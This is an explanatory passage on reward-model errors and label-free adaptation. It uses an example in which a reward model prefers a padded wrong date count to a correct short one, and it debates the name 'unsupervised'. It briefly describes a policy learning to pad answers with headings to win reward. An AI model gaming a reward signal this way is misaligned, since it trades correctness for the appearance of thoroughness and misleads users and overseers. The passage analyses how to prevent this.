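Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 3 March to 17 April. One response gives only the correct answer, "45 days". The other confidently gives the wrong answer, 44, along with three headed paragraphs about calendars. The reward model scores the short response 1 and the padded one 3.

| Source | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
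| Pretrained model | Prefers 45 if it can count the days and treats correctness as the main difference | It may make the same slip, or find thoroughness more prominent |
| Consistency | Rules out calling both answers correct | Either ranking is consistent |
| Principle: "Put correctness before style" | Tells the judge what to look for | The judge still has to find the error |
| Invariance to padding and tone | Gives the padded response the same score as a bare "44 days" | Whether 44 or 45 is right |
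| Date calculation | Rejects 44 | How long a correct answer should be |

The invariance removes the padded response's advantage, but the short response then scores higher only if the reward model can identify the correct number. Otherwise the two tie. The calculation determines which response is better without the reward model. It would not stop the policy from learning to write three paragraphs with headings and end with 45, but the invariance would.

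The cause of the original error also matters. If the old comparisons had no padded wrong answers, any judge that can count would help. If annotators had seen such answers and approved them, a judge trained on similar annotators' choices might approve this answer too, but the annotators' mistake wouldn't affect the calculation.

If the user had asked whether to visit Lisbon in March or April, the easiest remedy would be unavailable because no program could check the answer. The invariance would still remove the reward for padding, but the choice between two plain recommendations would depend on the pretrained model, a written principle or a person.

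### Is "label-free" the right name?

There is a reasonable case for keeping the name "unsupervised." Nobody has to judge the new outputs one by one, which is the work developers want to avoid. Researchers, including Wen and colleagues, also commonly call a method unsupervised if it uses no labels for the task at hand, even when it starts from a pretrained model. If the name excluded every method that uses a pretrained network, it would apply to almost nothing in modern language modeling.

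The case against it is that the supervision comes from earlier training. Qiu and colleagues write that the supervised signal is "already embedded in the pretrained prior", and they call the overall method semi-supervised. The objection is stronger for a commercial judge. Llama 2's chat models, for example, learned from about 3 million human preference judgements. A developer who uses such a judge doesn't need to buy labels, but still relies on someone else's labels and any errors in them.

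Label-free adaptation, as defined here, involves no new human judgements. ICM qualifies if the task description was already in place, and so does an existing judge that applies an existing constitution. A rule written after reading the policy's latest outputs does not qualify. If a developer notices the headings and tells the reward model to ignore them, that instruction is a new human judgement about those outputs, even though it is a sentence instead of a label.

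The name therefore describes the labeling cost accurately but is misleading about the evidence, which still comes from human judgements. A paper that uses a judge or a written rule should state whose judgements went into it and when people made them, because those details determine whether the judge is likely to share the reward model's mistakes.
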